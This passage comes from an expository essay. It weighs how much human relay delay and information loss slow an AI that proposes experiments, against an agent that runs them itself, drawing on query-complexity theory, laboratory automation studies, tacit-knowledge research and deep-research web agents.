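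A result about minimizing functions is less encouraging. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski, 2018) shows that even very large batches of queries can bring no faster progress than one query per round when the number of rounds is below roughly n^(1/3). This holds for bowl-shaped functions of n variables that may have sharp creases. With a million variables, the extra queries don't help for about the first 100 rounds.

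The simplest hard case is a chain in which each answer names the next place to look, as when a document cites a record that cites another record. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, calculated its cost exactly. There are k tables with m entries each. The searcher starts at a known entry in the first table, which gives the position of the relevant entry in the second, and so on to the last. With d rounds, where d is at most k, the smallest number of entries that always suffices is

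(k − d)m + d.

For ten tables of 1,000 entries, ten rounds take 10 queries, nine rounds take 1,009, five take 5,005 and one takes 9,001. Each round removed adds 999 queries. By contrast, halving the rounds in the million-position search, from 20 to ten, adds ten queries in total.

The proof imagines an opponent who fills in the tables while the searcher reads them. Whenever the searcher reads the current end of the chain, the opponent makes it point to an entry that the searcher has not yet read. The searcher can get past a table only by using a round on it or by reading all of it. Guessing at random does not remove the need for rounds either. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, proved that when checking whether data have some property, there is no general point beyond which extra rounds stop helping, even for randomized methods.

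In Huseynzade's problem, the searcher knows which tables are coming, but on the web, each page leads to its own set of further pages. If each page has 20 plausible links, following a chain of four pages takes four fetches in four rounds, while fetching in one round every page the chain might reach takes 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 fetches. The length of such chains in real searches has to be measured.

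### What makes a round expensive to remove

The number of extra queries needed to remove a round depends largely on how many different follow-up queries the answers could lead to. In the search for a cut-off, the first test has two possible results, and each leads to a different second test. Running all three tests at once takes one more query than running two in turn, and it saves a round. In the chain of tables, one answer can point to any of 1,000 entries, so looking them all up in advance takes 999 more queries. Huseynzade gives a general limit. If one round has q queries with v possible answers each, and the next has q′ queries, merging them adds at most (v^q − 1)·q′ queries.

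Many problems do better than this limit because most combinations of answers are impossible. Nine yes-or-no tests could in principle have 512 combinations of results, but nine tests for a cut-off have only ten. In the grouping problem, the comparisons within a block are useful whatever happens in the other blocks, so people can work on all the blocks at once. Few rounds are enough when people can list useful queries before they know the answers, but many are necessary when only one of a great many possible next queries matters and people can't tell which until they have the previous answer.

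An oracle's background knowledge can shorten the list of possible next queries. If it knows that the bug entered within a particular stretch of 10,000 versions, two rounds take 198 tests instead of 1,998. In a chain, a model that can narrow 1,000 possible entries to five can query all five in advance, using four extra queries. The lower bounds above apply to searchers without such knowledge.

### What real research lacks

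In most of these results, the learner knows the form of the answer in advance. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes the standard setting, in which a rule of a known form determines every label exactly and unlabeled examples are easy to get in large numbers. Scientists seldom know the form of the rule, and small changes to it can remove the benefit of choosing which examples to label.

Suppose items have a positive label only between two cut-offs. If that interval can be very short, many queries in a row can return negative labels without indicating where it is. Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) note in *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* that the worst-case number of queries is then back on the order of 1/ε, the same as for a passive learner. The learner again needs far fewer queries if it can also ask which way the underlying quantity is changing. For example,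 a doctor could say whether a patient is recovering or getting sicker. The kind of question an oracle may ask can therefore matter as much as the number of rounds.

Hanneke qualifies some of the negative results, which concern learners that must prove their answer is accurate. If the positive interval covers a tenth of the line, a few dozen random queries will almost certainly hit it, and binary search can then find both ends. So the learner finds a good rule quickly, although it may need many more labels to rule out a short interval if it has not yet seen a positive label.

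Choosing which examples to label can also bring only small gains in practice. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that it improved results by only 1–4% over random choice when labels were scarce. Making altered copies of the labeled data and learning from unlabeled data improved results by up to 60%. On tasks like these, choosing examples helps agents and oracles little, so an oracle can't lose much by choosing them in fewer rounds.

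A learner that lacks background knowledge can need more rounds. The grouping method above relied on knowing there were at most ten groups. *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) shows that without such a limit, a randomized three-round method needs on the order of n^(4/3)·k^(2/3) queries on some inputs, which is what the formula for known k gives for two rounds. For some bandit problems, *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds a sharp threshold at about log log T batches. Not knowing in advance how clearly the best option stands out greatly worsens a learner's performance below that threshold but has almost no effect above it.

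Real answers can also be wrong. If each test in the 20-round search has a 1% chance of error, the search fails about 18% of the time, because one mistake discards the correct half. If errors are independent, running each test three times and taking the majority result reduces this to about 0.6%. This takes 60 tests but no extra rounds, because the repeats can run in the same round.

Esfandiari and colleagues also considered rewards that can change arbitrarily over time, so results from one batch may not apply to the next. Matching a sequential learner then takes at least on the order of √(T/K) batches, or about 316 for a million trials of ten options, compared with about 20 or fewer when rewards don't change this way.

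Finally, the theorems count a thousand simultaneous queries as one round, however much equipment they need. If a laboratory can run only four tests at a time, like the simulated greenhouse in *SlowLab*, the million-position search takes nine rounds, because eight rounds can distinguish only 5^8 (390,625) positions. An agent running the laboratory itself would also need nine rounds, but it would not have to wait for a person between them.

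## Human delay compared with the length of the experiment

How much these waits matter depends on how long the experiments themselves take. Let r be the number of rounds, d the duration of an experiment, and h the relay delay, which is the time a person adds to each round by reading the proposal, setting it up and reporting the result. If everything in a round runs at the same time, the oracle's inquiry takes

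total time = r × (d + h).

An agent with an automatic handover that takes no time needs only r × d. The human relay therefore makes the inquiry longer by a factor of

(d + h)/d = 1 + h/d.

| Query | Duration | Relay delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 seconds | 60 seconds | 31 times |
| Incubation of a sample | 20 hours | 4 hours | 1.2 times |
| Clinical trial | 90 days | 1 day | 1.01 times |

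This factor doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but the total delay grows with each round. A hundred consecutive searches take 1 hour 43 minutes when relayed, instead of 3 minutes 20 seconds. The factor of 31 assumes that the system chooses each search instantly. If it spends 30 seconds reasoning before each one, a round takes the agent 32 seconds and the oracle 92, so relaying makes the inquiry only 2.9 times as long.

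*Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes judging automated laboratories by the information they gain per unit of cost, with time as one of the costs. By that standard, the delay from relaying through a human can change which experiment is best. Suppose a one-hour test yields 0.2 bits on average and a five-hour test yields 0.5. An agent that runs its own tests learns faster from the short one, at 0.2 bits an hour against 0.1. If the relay adds four hours to each test, the short test yields 0.04 bits an hour and the long one 0.056, so an oracle trying to learn as fast as possible should propose the long one.

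### Working hours and volume

The formula treats the person as always available. A machine can run a one-hour experiment 168 times a week, but one person on a 40-hour week can run it at most 40 times, even if the relay takes no time, so the person is slower by a factor of at least 4.2. Longer experiments fit around the working day better. A 20-hour incubation that starts at 1 p.m. ends at 9 the next morning, so one person can start five a week, while a machine completes 8.4. The slowdown is 1.7, compared with 1.2 if the person also worked weekends, because the result of Friday's run waits until Monday. A lost weekend adds little to a 90-day trial.

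*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection of the possible gains from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines run them in a closed loop. In the projection, continuous operation contributes a factor of two to three and active learning a factor of five to 20. An AI that only recommends experiments can keep the gain from active learning, and it loses the gain from continuous operation only if nobody works nights and weekends.

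The relay delay also grows with the size of the round, because a person needs time to handle each query. According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a person usually runs a few experiments a day, and rarely more than about ten reactions in organic chemistry. At ten a day, a round of 100 reactions takes two working weeks, even if each reaction lasts only an hour. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated system that handled 16 samples at a time and finished 688 experiments in eight days. Its developers estimated that each experiment would take half a day by hand, which would come to 344 days for all 688.

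These limits apply to people working by hand. A person who approves a list and loads a robot can relay hundreds of queries at once, and the equipment then limits the speed. According to *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), an agent can produce hundreds of plausible experiments an hour, while a scientist might propose a handful a week, so the laboratory quickly becomes the bottleneck. If proposals have to queue for a machine, a person can read them in the meantime without adding delay.

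### Fewer, wider rounds

Running more tests per round saves an oracle time only until the extra handling takes longer than the waits it avoids. Suppose that in the search among a million versions, each test takes ten minutes, and the person needs an hour per round plus five minutes per test. Testing one version at a time takes 20 rounds and 25 hours. Six rounds of nine tests take 11.5 hours. Three rounds of 99 tests take about 28 hours, because the person spends more than eight hours handling tests in each round. An agent with enough equipment could finish the six rounds of nine tests in one hour, so running more tests per round recovers only part of the time an oracle loses to human delay.

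Running experiments in large batches can work almost as well as running them in small ones. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024), in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, describe SAMPLE, a program that designs enzymes, has robots make and test them, and uses the results to design more. In simulations based on existing data for another group of proteins, they found only a slight benefit from smaller batches.

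### Choosing again before the results arrive

An oracle can send out its next query while a person is still working on the last one, just as a website picks an advertisement for one visitor before it has recorded whether the previous visitor clicked. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds to a learner's regret in stochastic problems, where each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but multiplies it in adversarial problems, where rewards may change arbitrarily.

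The stochastic case is easy to follow with the earlier example of treatments that cure 60% and 50% of patients. If results arrive 100 patients late, doctors treat the first 100 patients without any results. About half get the worse treatment, which costs five cures in expectation. After that, results arrive as steadily as they would without the delay. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give a method whose regret for two options is, leaving out constants,

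log(T)/Δ + σΔ/2,

where T is the number of choices, Δ is the difference between the options, and σ is the largest number of results outstanding at once. For 10,000 patients the terms are 92 and 5. For a million patients they are 138 and 5, so the cost of delay stays the same while the trial grows a hundredfold.

For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner in turn. Each copy waits for the result of its last choice before making another, so it can learn as if there were no delay. But a delay of 99 steps requires 100 copies, and each learns from only a hundredth of the results. If a learner's regret normally grows as √T over T steps, the copies' total regret grows as 100 × √(T/100), which is ten times what it would be without delay.

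Schlisselberg and colleagues give the best possible regret here as about √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T is the number of choices and D is the sum of all the delays. The delay term can be much larger than the first. With two options, 10,000 choices and a delay of 100 steps after each choice, the terms are 141 and 1,000. Both grow as √T when the delay is constant, so the delayed learner's regret stays about eight times that of a learner without delays, however long the experiment continues.

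Most laboratory questions are closer to the stochastic case, since an enzyme's melting point doesn't change while a report waits to be read. Even so, the added loss is small only if there are few outstanding results compared with the total number of choices. A learner that makes 200 choices with 100 results outstanding makes half of them before any result comes back. Regret also measures poor choices but not elapsed time, and someone still has to run every query the oracle sends out while it waits.

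### Amdahl's law and its converse

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If one step takes a share p of a process's total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Even if the step takes no time, the speedup is only 1/(1 − p). Gwern applies this to people who supervise machines. In his example of high-frequency trading, a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, so the system can never run more than twice as fast while the person remains. He adds that the gain from replacing the person grows as the AI improves. If the machine's part of a job takes nine minutes and the person's takes one, removing the person makes the job 1.1 times faster. Once the machine needs only six seconds, removing the person makes it 11 times faster.

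The same law also limits the speedup from removing the person. In Gwern's trading example, nearly everything except the person is computation, which better software can shorten. In an experiment on living cells, waiting for the cells may take most of the time. If each round consists of a 20-hour incubation and a four-hour relay through a person, removing the relay makes the round only 1.2 times faster, however good the AI becomes.

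Hebenstreit and colleagues work through a hypothetical biomedical project of 36 months. It has 24 months of reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of laboratory work, of which three are biological waiting time that nothing can shorten. They assume that a very advanced AI could speed up the mental work 100 times and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times. The project then takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

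In the fully automated version, biological waiting time rises from 8% of the project to 83%. If only the mental work speeds up, as with an oracle whose experiments people run at their present pace, the project takes 12.2 months, more than three times as long as the fully automated version. The whole difference comes from doing nine months of laboratory work in about 11 days. Robots that people start and stop could also provide much of that gain. The 11-day figure may be too optimistic, since seven of the eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed thought the assumed speed-up for running experiments was too high.

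Human procedures that stay slow also take up a larger share of a project as the rest of it speeds up. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite figures showing that ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Fifty days is under 5% of a 36-month project but almost half of a 3.6-month one. People may be working for only a small part of this kind of delay. Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers work for only about six hours on each review per round.

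### Where the time went in a search for materials

Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, separated the time lost to human delay from the effects of the other changes an automated loop makes. They studied a computer search for catalysts, in which each experiment is a long quantum-mechanical calculation of how strongly a molecule sticks to a metal surface. In the traditional approach, a researcher prepares the calculations, submits them to a shared computer, restarts those that fail or run out of time, and copies the results into a spreadsheet.

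Kavalsky and colleagues timed a researcher on the preparation and paperwork for one catalyst. The tasks took 49 minutes, and software did them in 15 seconds. Some single tasks became 1,000 times faster, but this saved only minutes. More time was lost when calculations ended while nobody was checking. To estimate this delay, they simulated a million jobs that ended at random times, with a researcher who checked less often outside working hours and least often at weekends. On average, about nine hours passed before the researcher checked a job that had ended.

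Their figures for a calculation with a molecule on the surface allow this breakdown:

| Change | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the wait for a person | 72 hours per calculation | 46 hours | 1.6 times |
| Better settings and starting guesses | 46 hours per calculation | 20 hours | 2.3 times |
| Choosing materials by learning from results | Random order | Guided order | 3 times |

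These factors multiply to the roughly tenfold speed-up that Kavalsky and colleagues report. An oracle could provide the threefold gain from better choices, and the gain from better settings doesn't require autonomy either. Only the factor of 1.6 comes from removing the person from the process. The threefold gain is probably an overestimate because, as they acknowledge, an experienced researcher would choose better than at random.

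The breakdown also shows that the same human delay adds proportionally more time when experiments are faster. The 26-hour wait makes a 46-hour calculation take 1.6 times as long, but it would make a 20-hour calculation take 2.3 times as long. The second figure might be lower in practice, since shorter calculations may need fewer restarts. A simple script could restart failed jobs while a person still approved each new material, which would remove much of the delay without letting the system run anything of its own choosing.

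### When experiments get shorter

Kavalsky and colleagues also considered replacing most of the calculations with a trained model that predicts their results, which raised the overall speed-up to between 15 and 20 times. Laboratory work is getting faster as well. One automated materials platform in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues cut sintering (fusing a powder with heat) from 2–6 hours to ten minutes. A four-hour relay makes a four-hour experiment take twice as long and a ten-minute experiment take 25 times as long.

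*AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, a review of work on proteins that attach to chosen targets, calls automation "a prerequisite rather than a convenience" once cycles of design and testing become weekly or daily. This is consistent with the time model, in which a one-day relay adds about 3% to a monthly cycle and 14% to a weekly one, and doubles a daily one. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* notes that many laboratory protocols include fixed waiting periods much longer than the time conditions take to settle. Better sensors could end these waits early, which would make human delay a larger share of the remaining time.

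When research is done entirely on computers, a person can already be the slowest part. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports that its research program completed 12 searches in an average of 32 minutes each, while a rival program took 42 minutes. A four-hour delay in answering a single question would last longer than seven of the 32-minute searches.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from everyday use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Anthropic did not time users' replies, but a 45-second reply would double the length of a median stretch and add less than 2% to a 45-minute one. Many users avoid this delay by letting the agent act without any approvals. New users did so in about 20% of sessions,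 and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%.

Physical laboratories have other delays that can hide the human one. A round of SAMPLE takes nine hours, so Rapp and colleagues calculated that 20 rounds could take one to two weeks. The rounds actually took just under six months, including a two-and-a-half-month pause for late shipments, as well as breakdowns and restocking. Rapp and colleagues estimated that human researchers would need six to 12 months for similar work. Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes GPT-5's work with an automated laboratory, where six rounds also took six months, although the planned incubation was only 20 hours.

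If relaying instructions through a person had added four hours to each of SAMPLE's 20 rounds, the project would have taken about 2% longer. If reliable robots and supplies had kept each round to nine hours, the same delay would have made the project 44% longer.

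## What is lost when a person carries the question and the answer

Passing questions and answers through a person can lose information as well as time. The equivalence between an agent and an oracle assumed that the person runs exactly the experiment the oracle proposed and reports everything an agent would have observed. In practice, written instructions never cover every detail, and people report what seems important to them. How much this limits the oracle's learning depends on how hard the missing information is to put into words and on what the person knows that the oracle doesn't.

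### Sticky information

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defines the "stickiness" of a piece of information as the extra expense of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. That expense may depend on the kind of information, how much of it there is, or the people giving and receiving it. He cites a study of 26 projects in which companies transferred technology abroad. Passing on the know-how made up between 2% and 59% of a project's cost, and 19% on average.

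Von Hippel argues that people tend to go where the sticky information is to solve a problem, and that they go back and forth if it is in two places. He and a colleague studied how engineers diagnosed 27 failures in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers watched a machine fail in the factory, took the test results to a laboratory two or three hours' drive away, and often had to return for more. They moved the work between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. Von Hippel (1998) reports in *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* that early empirical work had found a link between stickiness and where people solve problems.

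Each fact the engineers needed was easy to send, but nobody knew which facts the laboratory needed until someone had tried things out in the factory, and sending everything would have meant describing the whole factory. An oracle is like an engineer who can't leave the laboratory. It can ask for any fact it suspects is relevant, but each follow-up may add another round of question and answer, and it won't ask about something it has no reason to think matters.

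### What laser builders could not learn from papers

Some of the stickiest information is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. Swimmers stay afloat partly because they never empty their lungs completely, but few know they do this. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom von Hippel quotes, wrote in 1958 that an art nobody can specify in detail "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice".

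In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory announced it in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. They learned little more from the literature than what others had achieved and who had done it.

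Visits often failed too, because the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone considered insignificant, and a Canadian physicist noticed this only because of his earlier experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossibly difficult. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this fact would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

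Competing scientists sometimes kept quiet on purpose, answering their visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A helpful technician who reports only what an oracle asked for isn't withholding anything on purpose, but the oracle ends up equally uninformed.

### How much a report can carry

Let θ be the theory in question, y the observation and z the person's report of it. If the person bases the report only on the observation, then

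I(θ; z) ≤ I(θ; y),

where I is mutual information, the measure behind expected information gain. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that a report can't contain more about the theory than the observation did, and that no later analysis of the report can recover what it left out.

Suppose each result is a yes or a no, and the person reports the wrong one with probability p. Each report can then carry at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, compared with 1 bit for a perfect report. For p = 0.05, H(p) is 0.29, so each report carries at most 0.71 bits. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains the effect on a search by treating the search as a message sent over an unreliable line. Finding one faulty version among a million takes about 20 bits, so at no more than 0.71 bits per report, the search needs about 1.4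 times as many queries as it would with perfect reports. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the number of queries for n positions as log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), leaving out smaller terms.

| Reports that are wrong | Most information per report | Queries for a million versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 20 |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 22 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 28 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 38 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 72 |

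A searcher who wants to be sure of the answer needs a few more queries, about 31 for a 99% chance of success with 5% errors, by the bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). The proportional loss is smaller for experiments that were already uncertain. Test A in the earlier example, which provided 0.53 bits, still provides 0.42 if the person misreports the result 5% of the time.

These figures assume that the system knows how often reports are wrong and allows for it. An oracle that trusted every report in the 20-step search would reach the wrong version 64% of the time. People can also correct a misreport more easily than a faulty experiment, because they don't have to run anything again. If two people copy down each result independently and each gets 5% wrong, they will disagree on about one result in ten, which they can check against the record, and agree on a wrong answer only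 once in 400 results.

### Missing know-how, trimmed results and unmentioned context

Most losses are harder to see than a yes recorded as a no. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes physicists trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. The standard measure of this is the quality factor, and a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. A group in Glasgow passed 100 million in 1999, while a physicist from the Moscow team was visiting for the second time.

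Missing know-how changes the experiment before anyone has a result to report. The experimenters hung the crystal from a thread, and the Russians had written in a book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. But words could not convey the right amount, and too much or too little lowered the reading. The Glasgow group learned by watching their visitor, who sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. If a person followed an oracle's instructions but used too little grease, the oracle would receive an accurate report of a bad measurement and might conclude that the crystal was poor.

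Results are trimmed when a person runs an experiment well but reports only what the oracle requested. If the question is whether a sample passed a threshold, "no" answers it completely, but the full curve might have shown that the sample narrowly missed or that the instrument drifted halfway through. A doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic program must also choose what to leave out.

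Context goes missing when neither side thinks to mention it. Collins calls one form of this "mismatched salience", in which the expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of their apparatus for two and a half hours before each measurement. Their visitor pumped for half as long, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs and let him fit in more of them. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a reading. Sometimes the expert doesn't know that a habit matters, so even the right question won't reveal it.

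Ordinary misreporting also played a part. After his first visit, the Russian physicist left behind a crystal he believed was excellent. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on it and tried 20 ways of hanging it before he checked his notebooks and found it was not as good as he had said.

### What the person adds

The data-processing inequality applies only if the person's report depends on nothing but the observation. A technician who remembers that the same instrument gave false readings last month can add that to the report, which may then be more informative than the reading alone. An agent with only the instrument's output would not know about the earlier false readings.

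An agent would also share many of the oracle's gaps, because it writes its procedures from the same incomplete literature. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the literature language models learn from leaves out tacit knowledge and failed attempts. Papers seldom mention which published procedures need undocumented adjustments, or which materials several groups tried and dropped. To show that records of failures are useful, they cite a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did. A robot may also carry out a mistaken step that a skilled technician might have corrected. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for controlling laboratory robots, lists further problems that tests of such robots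 miss, including drifting equipment, variable reagents and contamination.

People may also notice results that a system would dismiss. Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. They suspect that a model trained on the literature of the time would have discarded the pattern. They also cite tests with more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields, where AI agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs. Newer models may do better, as Sonnet 4.6 did with feedback about genes. People are not reliable at this either, since other scientists were hostile to Shechtman's finding for several years.

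If a skilled technician fixes a bad step but reports only that the experiment worked, the oracle will attribute the success to the procedure it wrote. It may then propose the same bad step again.

### Trials with people in the relay

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how well novices could use AI advice in a real laboratory. Seventy-seven people had access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked on five biology tasks without help from anyone else. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of three tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

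The group with models did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The gain was far smaller than people had expected from the models' scores on written biology tests.

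Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because demonstrations convey manual skills better than text does. Two fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image, so the models could judge their work only from written descriptions. But people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues checked this. The models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong materials, and the trial can't separate the effect of bad advice from that of people failing to put good advice into practice. Some manual skills were easier to pass on than laser building. More than half the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

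Information can get lost even when there is no manual work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better than the people using them. The participants either didn't get the best answers out of the models or didn't use them. In both trials people decided what to ask, whereas an oracle would propose the next step itself, which might avoid some of these failures.

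*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, an AI system that watches and guides people as they make tiny devices in a cleanroom at Harvard. The user wears goggles that send the AI live video and can also track the hands and eyes. The AI works out which step the user has reached, points out mistakes and displays what to do next. Its guidance included details missing from the written procedures, because Lin and colleagues had recorded experts at work and matched the recordings to those procedures.

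APEX identified the current step 51% more accurately than general-purpose models. With its help, novices ran a plasma-etching machine as productively as a typical experienced user, and in another task they made a film of the right thickness on the first attempt. Novices who had only the manual often failed to complete the etching and never completed the film task. This comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the video and how much from having an assistant at all. Experienced researchers also used APEX to develop a new procedure for making soft brain probes from rubbery materials that normally don't survive standard fabrication. People did all the physical work, so an oracle could collaborate in the same way.

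### Restoring what the relay loses

The simplest remedy is to send the oracle the instrument's complete output instead of a person's summary. This keeps results that the person would have left out and prevents copying errors. A script can upload the files without giving the oracle any control over the instrument. But the files contain only what the instrument measures, so they would show a low reading from the sapphire and nothing about the grease.

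Video can capture know-how and context that nobody thought to write down, including habits nobody has recognized as important. A camera would have recorded the thread passing over the physicist's nose, but the oracle would still have to realize that this mattered. A camera also can't record how a greased thread feels. Bisht and colleagues recommend that experienced researchers annotate such recordings so that future models can learn from them. Video is less dependable for conveying the AI's instructions to the person. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading models that generate instructional videos for laboratories and found that the scenes often looked right while required steps were missing, out of order or hard to see.

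In a structured log, the person records the same details every time, such as batch numbers, temperatures, departures from the procedure and failed attempts. This restores the context that the log's designer anticipated. Collins suggests that scientists also report how many attempts their first success took and how many a success takes now. An oracle could use these numbers to interpret a failure. Suppose it rates a procedure as equally likely to be sound or useless. If a sound procedure works nine times in ten, one failure reduces the probability that it is sound to 9%. If a sound procedure works only once in seven attempts, one failure reduces it only to 46%, and the oracle should ask the person to try again.

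Even very thorough records leave gaps. Collins mentions a later article on the TEA laser that included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Thorough records also take time to produce. Von Hippel points out that making information easier to transfer is more worthwhile when people will need it repeatedly, so a detailed log makes more sense for a laboratory that will run 500 similar experiments than for one that will run a single test.

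Another option is to divide the work so that the two sides have to exchange less information. Von Hippel describes how makers of custom computer chips used to design each circuit for the customer, send a prototype, and revise it when it was wrong. They later gave customers design software with the limits of the manufacturing process built in, and customers worked out the circuits themselves. An oracle could likewise specify the measurement it wants and leave the technician to adjust the grease until the readings stop improving. The technician, who can see and feel the apparatus, then runs many small trials without reporting each one, but the oracle no longer chooses those trials.

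## Web research agents: what long chains of searches add

A person who relays results to an AI loses less information from web searches than from laboratory work, because search results are already text and can be copied in full. Relaying them mainly adds delay, which grows with every search. Deep-research agents, which are language models that search repeatedly before they answer, can make dozens of searches for a single question.

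### The deep-research loop

Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes an agent that writes queries, reads the results, identifies what it still doesn't know, and searches again. Most agents of this kind go through roughly the same steps:

1. The model plans what it needs to find out.
2. It writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of pages with short excerpts.
3. It picks a page, and a program fetches the text.
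4. The model, or a cheaper second model, extracts the relevant facts.
5. The model revises its plan in light of those facts and returns to step 2.
6. When it has enough evidence or has used up its budget, it stops and writes the answer.

The model only writes text, and separate software runs the queries and pastes in the results. One set of instructions in *AgentGym-RL* (2025) tells the model to write its query, stop, and wait for outside input before continuing. A person could supply that input by hand, and the model would receive the same text.

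*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) treats the loop as a decision problem. At step t the model's state is

sₜ = (hₜ, bₜ),

where hₜ is everything it has read and written so far and bₜ is the number of searches it has left. Each search reduces b by one. At zero, the model can keep reasoning but has to answer from what it has already found.

### Why the second query has to wait

Take an invented question: "The winner of the 1962 Marlow Prize set her last novel in a real lighthouse. In which town did the engineer who built it die?" An agent might search as follows:

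| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Marlow Prize 1962 winner | Edith Carrow |
| Edith Carrow last novel lighthouse | Brannock Light |
| Brannock Light engineer | Tobias Venn |
| Tobias Venn engineer death | Port Ellery |

Each query after the first contains a name from the previous result. Before the first search, the system could only write the second query with a blank for the author's name, or write one version for every novelist who might have won. This is the chain of tables from the theory of rounds, in which removing each round requires many extra queries.

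Some of the searches could still run at the same time. If two writers shared the prize, the agent could look up both their last novels at once. It could also use another clue and search for novels set in lighthouses while it looks up the prize. If only a few such novels exist, this might save a round. But if the first page gives the wrong winner, the next three searches can all succeed and still lead to the wrong town.

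### BrowseComp and its successors

In 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that need this kind of searching. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers. They confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's research agent could not solve them.

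In one published example, the task is to identify a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show between the 1960s and the 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. Many characters fit any one clue, so an agent has to find candidates and check them against the other clues.

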